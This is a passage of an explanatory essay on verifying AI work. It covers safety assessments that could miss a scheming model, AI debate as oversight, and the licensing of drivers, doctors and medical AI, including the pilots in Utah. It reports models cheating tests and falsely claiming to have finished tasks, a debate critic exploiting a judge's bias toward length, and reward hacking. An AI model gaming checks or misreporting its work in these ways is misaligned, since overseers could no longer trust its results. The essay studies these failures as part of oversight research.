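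Wentworth answered that checking is hard when the checker must handle every possible input, and that this matters most when she faces an adversary. Someone who wants to deceive her will look for flawed work that seems fine to her. Another reader likewise said of the halting example that "the problem is adversarial inputs".

Christiano accepted that an attacker hiding a flaw in software has an advantage, because the attacker needs only one hiding place and the defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that once somebody points out a security hole, others can usually confirm it quickly, and that a second AI can do the searching. He asked for an example of a hole that stays hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He also mentioned juries, which often seem unable to tell which lawyer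 is right even though each lawyer can attack the other's case.

Christiano has the better argument about software, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Many other disputes can't be settled by such a demonstration. As another reader objected, confirming individual flaws also never shows that none remain, and a supervisor about to rely on a system wants to know whether any do.

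Another example from the comments suggests a partial solution. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but a checker who receives only the product must factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also supplies the primes, checking is easy. A supervisor can therefore make checking easier by requiring evidence with the work, provided that short evidence exists for that kind of work.

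Part of the dispute comes from confusing "easier" with "easy". In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways that buyers don't notice, and he expects alignment work delegated to AI to have the same problem. This is compatible with Leike's claim, because reviewing a keyboard takes far less effort than designing one but can still miss a serious fault. A hidden fault in a keyboard does little harm, but a supervisor deciding whether to release a powerful AI system needs a check that is good enough, no matter how much easier it is than doing the work.

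### Why some work is hard to verify

People call work "hard to verify" for quite different reasons, and only some of the difficulties yield to money or time.

| Difficulty | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is slow | A strategy memo whose predictions come due in six months | Time |
| The check is expensive | Repeating an experiment that needed a huge computing cluster | Money |
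| People dispute the standard | How much credit an essay deserves for originality | Deciding whose standard counts |
| No available judge knows enough | A new result in string theory, judged by someone who isn't a physicist | Money, if experts exist |
| The check is unsafe to run | Whether a powerful AI system would seize control if it could | Safer tests, though they may measure something else |

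Money does little to speed up slow feedback. A developer could have a model write 10,000 memos at once, but would still wait six months for the first results and could train on only two rounds a year. Expensive checks are probably the least lasting obstacle, since people can pay for them when the work is valuable enough, and costs often fall. Paying for more opinions doesn't resolve a dispute over the standard itself.

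Hiring experts to judge an AI system's work is possible only while there are people qualified to judge it. AI can help less qualified judges, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, finds it hard to see how such help would let typical online workers evaluate new string theory. If AI systems produce work that is beyond every physicist, physicists will be in the same position as those workers.

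### How a safety assessment could go wrong without sabotage

The safety of a very capable AI system is hard to judge because it involves most of these difficulties at once. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe. AI agents and human researchers study the new model and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

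*Fuzzy tasks* lack clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly which images show a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one. In other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", although they had no good evidence for it.

Safety research includes at least two difficult fuzzy tasks. The first is judging how much proxies, such as tests of honesty or readings of a model's internal activity, reveal about how the model actually behaves. Researchers rely on these proxies because they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. The second task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

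An agent trained on human approval learns to produce research that reviewers accept. If the reviewers' judgement is flawed, training removes only the errors they notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which would let the model under test work out what the test is for. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

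Models already misrepresent their work, especially on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Even if every individual result is sound, the overall estimate can be wrong because the results share an assumption. Suppose researchers initially put the chance that a model is scheming at 20% and then run ten studies. A safe model always gets a reassuring result, while a scheming model has a 25% chance of getting one in any given study. All ten results are reassuring. If the studies' errors are independent, a scheming model would get ten reassuring results with probability 0.25^10, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4 million.

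Suppose all ten studies depend on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, every study gives a reassuring result whatever the model is like. Each study can still have a 25% chance of missing a scheming model, 10% because of the theory and 15% for other reasons, so a reviewer who reads any one of them will find its stated uncertainty correct. But the chance that the model is scheming is now about 1 in 41, and ten more studies based on the same theory would barely change it.

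Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI agents, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a shared mistake, but here the mistake might go unnoticed until the developer had deployed a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues show how such a failure could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

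### When the direct test is too dangerous

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for AISI's alignment team, discusses this missing feedback in more detail. More direct tests are often less safe. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to people.

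A developer can test a system meant to make money gradually, moving from safe tests to direct ones. The system can trade with pretend money, then with real money, and eventually try to raise the value of a company. Each step is riskier, but the developer can still learn from even a bad failure at the last one. Some vague tasks also have measurable consequences. A document about company culture is hard to score, but a good one may eventually raise profits.

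A developer could directly test whether a superintelligent system is safe only by releasing it and seeing whether a catastrophe followed. If one did, there might be no chance to correct the system. Safer substitutes, such as asking people whether alignment research looks good, may reward research that only looks good. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

How serious this is depends on whether lessons from present models still apply to much more capable ones, and on how gradually models improve. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can learn from failures that do limited damage, such as the exercise in which Mythos 5 went on to attack real organisations. If ability jumps sharply, the first failure they can learn from could be catastrophic.

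### Judging the process behind the work

If people can't judge a piece of research directly, they can try to judge how it was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating outputs from evaluating the process behind them, which includes the AI and its training. Someone who inspects a calculator's circuits instead of checking its sums is evaluating the process. With an AI that does research, people can study its behaviour on tasks they can check, learn how that behaviour carries over to other tasks, and look inside the model for signs of deception. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour could be extremely powerful even without much ability to look inside, provided the model isn't scheming. Such studies are harder to interpret when the model can tell it is being tested.

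Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure whether a skill carries over to a task if nobody can judge performance on it. Suppose a developer wants a model that can design good tests of honesty, and trains it to predict the results of existing tests. The model learns what those tests measure, which may not be honesty. The objection is serious, but evidence about the process still has some value, because researchers can study how skills carry over between tasks they can judge and may find patterns that hold more widely.

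Carlsmith's optimism rests on the kind of work involved. He divides research into three sorts:

- In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a definite measurement improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment is informative, a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to rely on thinking about it.

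Much alignment research consists of experiments on models. Carlsmith counts this as normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else, including conceptual research. Companies in other fields also need better ways to evaluate AI's work, so they will probably help pay for them, though perhaps too late.

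This order seems sensible, but experimental work still involves fuzzy judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. METR's researchers, for example, rejected the evaluations that models designed.

Leike has become more optimistic overall, but *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote in 2026 after moving to Anthropic, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's research on supervising capable models focused on them for much of 2025. He thinks automated research can make a lot of progress without solving them, because people can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. Models could also try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate those many times. A reader replied that models which make the same mistakes can't correct each other as independent human groups do.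 The reader also said that small judgements, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, are part of all research, so nobody can separate them out and check them. Replication would catch flukes, but a model that repeats its own experiment may misinterpret the result in the same way again.

### Debate between AIs

Another approach is to have AI systems help with the judging. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides who is right. The hope is that a debater can expose a flaw that the judge would never have found alone. (Irving is also one of the authors of *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*.)

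A debate could reduce a large question to a small one. For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a million numbers, and the judge has time to check only one addition. She asks each for the running total at the halfway point. If they disagree there, the dispute lies in the first half, and if they agree, it lies in the second. She then repeats the question for the disputed half. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single addition, which she can check herself. If one debater gave a wrong total and the other knows the correct running total at every point, the first will have to defend a false addition.

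Arguments about the real world rarely divide so neatly, so researchers have tested debate on questions where they know the answer and the judge doesn't. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. It went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argued for one side.

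Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar experiment on unfamiliar science and technology, with 507 people across all its versions. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy left it at about 50%. The judges started below chance, so tossing a coin would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%, which makes the improvement less impressive. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the question after the debate brought no further gain.

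AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be due to chance) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. One debater always had to defend the false answer, which may mislead a judge that already knows the right one but is easily persuaded.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with answers it considered correct. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no clear difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's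 claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, so people may not need a full debate.

These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it in training, where a model has many chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. One model both wrote solutions to maths problems and played a critic who argued that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If it accepted a solution six of the eight times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

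Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Staying accurate for longer may matter more than reaching a higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

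Debate also gave the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly.

All these tasks had known answers, so it is uncertain whether the results will carry over to a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle one, because some of the smaller questions still require judgement and their answers are uncertain in related ways. In the example of the ten studies, a good critic might help greatly by pointing out that they all depend on one theory, but the judge would still have to decide how likely the theory is to be false. If she says 10%, the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in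 41, and if she says 1%, it is about 1 in 400. The debaters can argue for either figure, but she can't decide between them by checking a single addition.

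## What does a licensing test establish about a person?

Most patients can't tell whether a diagnosis is right, and most clients can't tell whether their lawyer has drafted a sound contract. Governments therefore allow only licensed people to do such work, and some people now propose licensing AI systems too. Michael Kane writes in *The Role of Licensure Tests* that the purpose of a licence is to protect the public from unnecessary risk, not to guarantee excellent service or rank practitioners. Kane was then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops exams for American lawyers.

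Failing a licensing test is stronger evidence that someone isn't ready to practise than passing is evidence that they are. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law will put clients at risk, but one who knows it may still be a poor negotiator.

### Papers, performances and supervised work

A British learner driver first takes a multiple-choice theory test, which a computer can mark from an answer key. The road test needs a human examiner, who watches for 48 kinds of fault and judges whether each one is dangerous, serious or a less serious "driving fault" (Baughan and Sexton, *Driving Tests*, 2001). A learner fails for one dangerous or serious fault, or for 16 driving faults.

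Medical licensing usually requires a degree, written exams and supervised work in a hospital. Many medical schools and some licensing bodies also use simulated patients, often actors trained to present the same symptoms to every candidate. In an *objective structured clinical examination*, candidates move through a series of stations, where they might question a simulated patient about chest pain and then interpret an X-ray. An examiner at each station fills in a checklist or gives an overall rating.

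Kane explains why watching candidates do the real job rarely works as a test for a broad profession. A legal case can take months, and a beginner's mistake could ruin a client. People's performance also varies a lot from one task to the next, even when well-trained teams rate it. The US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside test with real patients. When two examiners each rated the same candidate in a different situation, they agreed no more often than chance would predict (a kappa of about 0).

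An apprenticeship provides far more observations than a licensing test, but supervisors keep beginners away from the riskiest work, which matters most to the public. Their standards also vary, and they may find it hard to be impartial about someone they work with every day.

### From a performance to a decision

Kane also developed a general method for examining what conclusions a test score can support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, describes the four inferences that lead from a candidate's performance to a decision about her. The table applies them to a learner driver.

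| Step | What the tester infers | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From performance to score | The examiner recorded her faults correctly | Examiners who watch the same drive agree |
| From score to other test items | She would get a similar result on another route or another day | Candidates who take the test twice get the same result |
| From test to real work | She will also drive safely alone, at night and in the rain | The test covers the skills that driving requires, and people with better results have fewer accidents |
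| From there to the decision | She should have a licence | The cut score is reasonable, and licensing on this basis does more good than harm |

The whole argument fails if any step fails, so the guide advises testers to examine the most doubtful step most closely. For a multiple-choice exam, that is usually the step from exam scores to real work. A machine scores the exam, which can cover 200 topics in a day, but choosing the best of four options is not much like treating a patient. Supervised practice is real work, but different supervisors may score it differently.

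Kane (2012) explains in *What the Bar Examination Must Achieve* that the step from the exam to real work is also the hardest to check. Nobody has a good overall measure of how well lawyers serve their clients, and income and awards are poor substitutes. People who fail the exam don't practise, so researchers can't find out whether they would have done worse than those who passed. Test developers rely mainly on experts' judgement that the questions cover what a beginner needs to know.

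### How experts choose the cut score

Even a test with a perfect answer key involves a lot of judgement. Someone has to choose the topics, decide the test's length, and word the options so that one is clearly best. Someone also has to choose the *cut score*, the lowest passing score. Kane says it should be high enough to protect the public but not so high that it excludes people who are ready to practise.

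A common way to set it is the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each item, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would get it right. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that he or she expects from the candidate. This example has three experts and four items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Expected score |
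|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Expert B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Expert C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The cut score is the average, (2.6 + 2.8 + 2.4) / 3 = 2.6 out of 4, or 65%. (Nobody can score exactly 2.6 on this tiny test, so a candidate needs three right answers.)

The choice of experts can greatly affect how many candidates fail. Expert C alone would have set the cut at 60%, and Expert B at 70%. Suppose candidates' scores on a full-length paper follow a bell curve with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 8 points. A cut of 60% would then fail 3% of them, 65% would fail 11%, and 70% would fail 27%. Experts may also disagree about how much risk the public should bear, and a larger panel wouldn't settle that disagreement.

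### Would the same person pass again?

A candidate who passes by one point might well have failed on another day. As Kane observes, officials treat the matter as closed because the candidate passed the test he actually took. Testers still want to know how often a second test would give a different result.

Baughan and Sexton report an experiment in which 366 British learners, all volunteers, took two driving tests within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result during the second test. Baughan and Simpson (1999) had published the experiment's first findings from 20 test centres in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*.

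Only 64% of learners got the same result both times. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 80 (58%) passed the second, compared with 75 (33%) of the 229 who failed the first. A pass was therefore weak evidence that a learner would pass again. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, works out at about 0.25.

Baughan and Sexton think most of the inconsistency came from the learners, many of whom took the test when they were barely good enough to pass on a good day. The examiners were probably not the main cause, because two examiners in the same car nearly always agreed on the result. Baughan and Sexton illustrate the learners' inconsistency with a simple model in which serious faults occur at random. If a learner makes an average of m serious faults per test, the chance of making none, and so passing, is e^(−m).

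| Average serious faults per test | Chance of passing | Chance of the same result twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 52% |
| 1 | 37% | 53% |
| 2 | 14% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% |

The test gives consistent results for very good and very bad drivers, but those in between have close to an even chance of passing. A learner who averages half a serious fault per test will probably pass. Unless she improves, she'll then make at least one serious fault on about two in every five drives of the same length and difficulty.

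A longer test would help, and so would counting minor faults, which are more frequent. Britain introduced the limit on minor driving faults in May 1999 because of evidence that they help identify people at higher risk of accidents. Baughan and Sexton note that the limit could also make the test more consistent, but it was so high that fewer than 1 in 200 candidates failed because of it.

Clinical examinations address this problem with many short tasks. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, a study at Heidelberg's medical faculty, estimated the reliability of a ten-station examination at 0.82, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent scores. Earlier studies it cites found values between 0.51 and 0.80. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of dental education, found values from about 0.61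 to 0.86.

The formula given earlier for panels of essay readers also works for stations. A reliability of 0.82 with ten stations implies a correlation of about 0.31 between any two of them. This is the same as the correlation between two readers in the 1961 essay study. With only five stations, the reliability would fall to about 0.69.

A reliability figure may not show that some examiners are harsher than others. In *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty*, three kinds of examiner scored the communication skills of 32 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology. Scores from each kind were about equally reliable, at 0.75 to 0.78, but specialists gave an average of 49, doctors from other fields 54, and simulated patients 65. With a pass mark of 60, the average trainee would have failed if scored by specialists but passed if scored by simulated patients.

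### Do better scores go with better work?

Baughan and Sexton also matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with questionnaires about their first six months on the road. Men who had passed with many driving faults reported no more accidents than men who had made few, and among women, faults and accidents were only weakly related.

But drivers with many faults also drove fewer miles and drove less often at night. Once Baughan and Sexton allowed for age, mileage and night driving, people with more faults did have more accidents. The test had apparently detected something about how safely they drove, and they had kept their accidents down by driving less. It is unclear whether driving less is a reason to license them, since they could start driving more at any time.

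Some causes of accidents are hard to see in a test. TRL, the British laboratory where Baughan and Sexton worked, found that new drivers who tended to drive fast or break the rules had more accidents. A candidate can easily suppress those habits while an examiner is in the car. For the same mileage, accident rates were also much lower in the second six months after the test than in the first. DSA's *On the road to independence* lists experience after the test among the few things known to reduce the risk of a crash.

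The most direct evidence about doctors comes from *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014), which studied 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained abroad and taken part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, the study found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 4% lower mortality.

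A larger study followed, covering nearly 200,000 hospital stays and more than 1,750 doctors, including American graduates. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presents it as further support for the exam. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data with a model that separates the influence of doctors from that of hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% interval 1% to 11%). About 27 in every 1,000 of these patients died in hospital, so that difference amounts to one or two fewer deaths per 1,000.

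The Sheriff of Sodium's blog post *Journal Club* (2024) argues that the larger study proves very little. The researchers worked for the board that runs the exam, exam fees paid for the research, and nobody else has the scores needed to repeat it. The study also attributes each patient's outcome to one doctor, though many people treat a patient in hospital. And high scorers get better training and better jobs, which could explain the result even if the exam measured nothing useful about medicine.

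The point about teamwork is strong, and the reanalysis supports it. Abulela and colleagues attribute only 5% of the variation in mortality to doctors and 12% to hospitals. Using a different model, they also got much the same result as the original study, but this wasn't an independent check because the exam board employs most of them.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) answers part of the objection about better jobs. The study compared newly trained doctors within the same hospitals, so differences between hospitals can't explain the result, although better training still could. It covered 6,898 doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a specialist certification exam had 8.0% lower mortality within seven days than patients of doctors in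 the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, the difference is about three deaths per 1,000 patients.

Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of their training were not associated with any of the outcomes. Surprisingly, a written exam was a better predictor than the ratings of people who had watched the doctors work. A likely reason is that supervisors in different places rate by different standards, while everyone who takes the exam is graded by the same standard. Ratings may still identify problems, such as rudeness to nurses, that don't affect seven-day mortality.

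All these studies probably understate how much the skills tested in the exams matter, because they leave out the people who failed. But they don't show that a licensing exam improves care. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research for the UK's General Medical Council in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*. Only 24 of the papers they considered contained evidence about validity, and most of the rest were opinion or description. Exam scores were correlated with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but nobody had compared care before and after a country introduced an exam.

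### Who takes the test, and how often

The chance that someone who passes is competent also depends on who takes the test, even when the questions, examiners and cut score stay the same. Suppose a test passes 95% of competent candidates and 20% of incompetent ones. If 800 of 1,000 candidates are competent, 760 of those pass, along with 40 of the 200 incompetent candidates, so 5% of those who pass are incompetent. If only 300 are competent, 285 of those pass, along with 140 of the 700 incompetent candidates, so 33% of those who pass are incompetent.

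Passing a medical exam is therefore stronger evidence of competence because the candidates have already been through medical school. If anyone could take the exam, a pass would be weaker evidence, even if the exam were just as good. Two British studies that Archer and colleagues cite may show something similar. Foreign-trained doctors who had qualified through the UK's test for them did less well than British graduates in later exams and training reviews. Archer and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, and language or unfair treatment could also have played a part.

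Retakes weaken the evidence further. In the case with 800 competent candidates, suppose everyone who failed tries again with the same chance of passing as before. Another 38 competent and 32 incompetent people pass, and the share of licence holders who are incompetent rises from 5% to 8%. In the model of the driving test, a learner who averages two serious faults per test has a 52% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes, and some critics conclude from this that it doesn't protect the public.

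That conclusion doesn't account for the studying or practising that people mostly do between attempts. Baughan and Sexton argue that the main function of the driving test is to make people train, since Britain doesn't require learners to take any lessons. A test could then do some good even if it were useless at telling its actual candidates apart, as long as it failed much worse drivers reliably enough that they kept practising instead of booking a test. A learner who averages four serious faults has a 2% chance of passing, so she has good reason to wait.

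### What the test leaves to other institutions

Schools cover skills that don't fit into an exam. A law student can spend months on a project, and dozens of teachers see her work over several years. Kane regards schooling and exams as complementary, because teachers can assess more kinds of work while exams apply a more consistent standard.

Exams also can't measure honesty or diligence very well, since a dishonest candidate can give the answers an honest person would. American bar authorities therefore look into candidates' pasts for things like serious crimes or lies. These checks can identify people with a bad record, but like the exam, they aren't designed to predict how anyone will behave.

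Supervision protects the public while a new doctor gains experience, because a senior colleague can correct her before a mistake reaches the patient. Most new drivers, by contrast, go from driving with an instructor or parent to driving alone on the day they pass their test.

When something has gone wrong, a court hearing a negligence case can use records and expert witnesses to examine what a doctor did for one patient, whereas the licensing exam could only sample what she might do. The prospect of being sued also gives her, her hospital and their insurers a reason to take care long after she has passed the exam.

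Finally, the authorities can take a licence away. A British driver who gets six penalty points within two years of passing loses the licence and has to take both tests again. Doctors can lose theirs for incompetence or misconduct. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked exam results to disciplinary records and found that low scores in postgraduate exams predicted such sanctions. But regulators can act only on what patients, colleagues and the police report to them.

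## Can AI systems be licensed as doctors and drivers are?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical AI as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, and most do one narrow job, such as classifying suspicious spots in the lungs. Regulators can test such a tool on a fixed set of cases. A general language model can interpret a lab result, suggest a dose and counsel a patient in one conversation, which is closer to what a clinician does. Some doctors and health-policy researchers therefore want to license these systems the way states license clinicians.

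### Two proposals for medicine

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose a scheme that follows a clinician's career. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises its stages:

- The system passes national exams in the skills it will use.
- It works under supervision in approved health systems, in what the proposal calls an AI "residency".
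- It receives a licence that lists the tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much independence.
- Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow, and can switch the system off if its results are poor.
- The system retakes updated tests every year, and a board reviews its clinical results.
- The board investigates complaints, and can order changes to the system or suspend or revoke its licence.

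In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal for AI that works with little or no supervision. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that clinic, such as taking histories and recommending next steps. The licence would last a year or two, and a new federal office would run the scheme.

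The median is much harder to reach than the USMLE's pass mark, which nearly every human candidate eventually reaches. But it compares the AI with other candidates, not with what patients need. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, also argues that passing an exam of this kind is no longer a meaningful benchmark. Models can excel at exam questions and still make things up, tell patients what they want to hear, or behave unpredictably in a clinic. He would keep exams, but wants new ones that test for those weaknesses.

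In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the first proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" that leaves critical details open. Someone would still have to check each model for its own potential harms before release, so some central regulation would probably have to continue. They consider liability for errors a difficult question, and they doubt whether a licensing body for AI could have the expertise that medical boards have in judging clinicians.

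The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have already introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) distinguishes AI that gives information from AI that acts on its own, and sorts medical conditions into tiers of risk. It would also have a state declare that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners.

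### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah already lets AI systems do part of a doctor's job, though it doesn't call this a licence. The state can agree to suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to test a new use of AI. Under such an agreement, Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. If the answers raise no concerns, the system sends a renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor. The system may not prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

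Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision after it is made. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks.

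Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, as reported by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician also reviewed. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommendations, so the second approved about two-thirds of those the first had not.

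The 97% is generous because a case counted as agreement if either of two people agreed, which can only raise the figure. The physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it failed to ask about something important. Public documents don't show whether the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes, according to a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Some medicines on the system's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use.

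Nonalgorithmic also reports that from January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If those 13 were all completed, they made up more than 2% of completed renewals. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents but says the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

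Bressman objects more to the order in which Utah did things than to automated renewals. Doctronic chose its own benchmarks, persuaded the state that they were adequate, and began treating patients before it had published any data on renewals. Its one study, by company scientists, compared diagnoses in 500 urgent-care consultations, where the AI's first choice matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Diagnosing a sore throat, though, is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Bressman also thinks the system is a medical device under the FDA's guidance, and the FDA hasn't authorised it.

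Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Cabrera (2026) reports in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* that the board asked the state to suspend it, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. Their approval addresses the worry about immediate danger, but the board was also asking what evidence would justify the next phase.

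A later agreement does specify such evidence. Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 97% would have fallen short of the first threshold, even though Doctronic counted generously. But physicians themselves may not be able to meet these thresholds. If two careful physicians disagree about 5% of renewals, a system can agree with only one of them on each of those, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 97.5%. If a system did reach 99%, part of the reason might be that reviewers tend to approve whatever they see.

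Utah has since gone beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams to new patients based on photographs and structured questions. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it does not treat severe acne. Because these limits mean that a mistake will usually result in a patient getting the wrong cream, they probably protect patients more than the AI's agreement with clinicians does, which the company puts at 96%.

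### What an exam for people takes for granted

The last section described the four inferences that lead from a candidate's performance to a licence. Each works differently when the candidate is an AI.

| Inference | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| From performance to score | Examiners may disagree | Examiners may disagree just as much |
| From score to other test items | She has seen few of the questions before | It may have seen many of them in training |
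| From test to real work | She brings ordinary abilities that nobody tests | It may lack some of them, and an update can change the rest |
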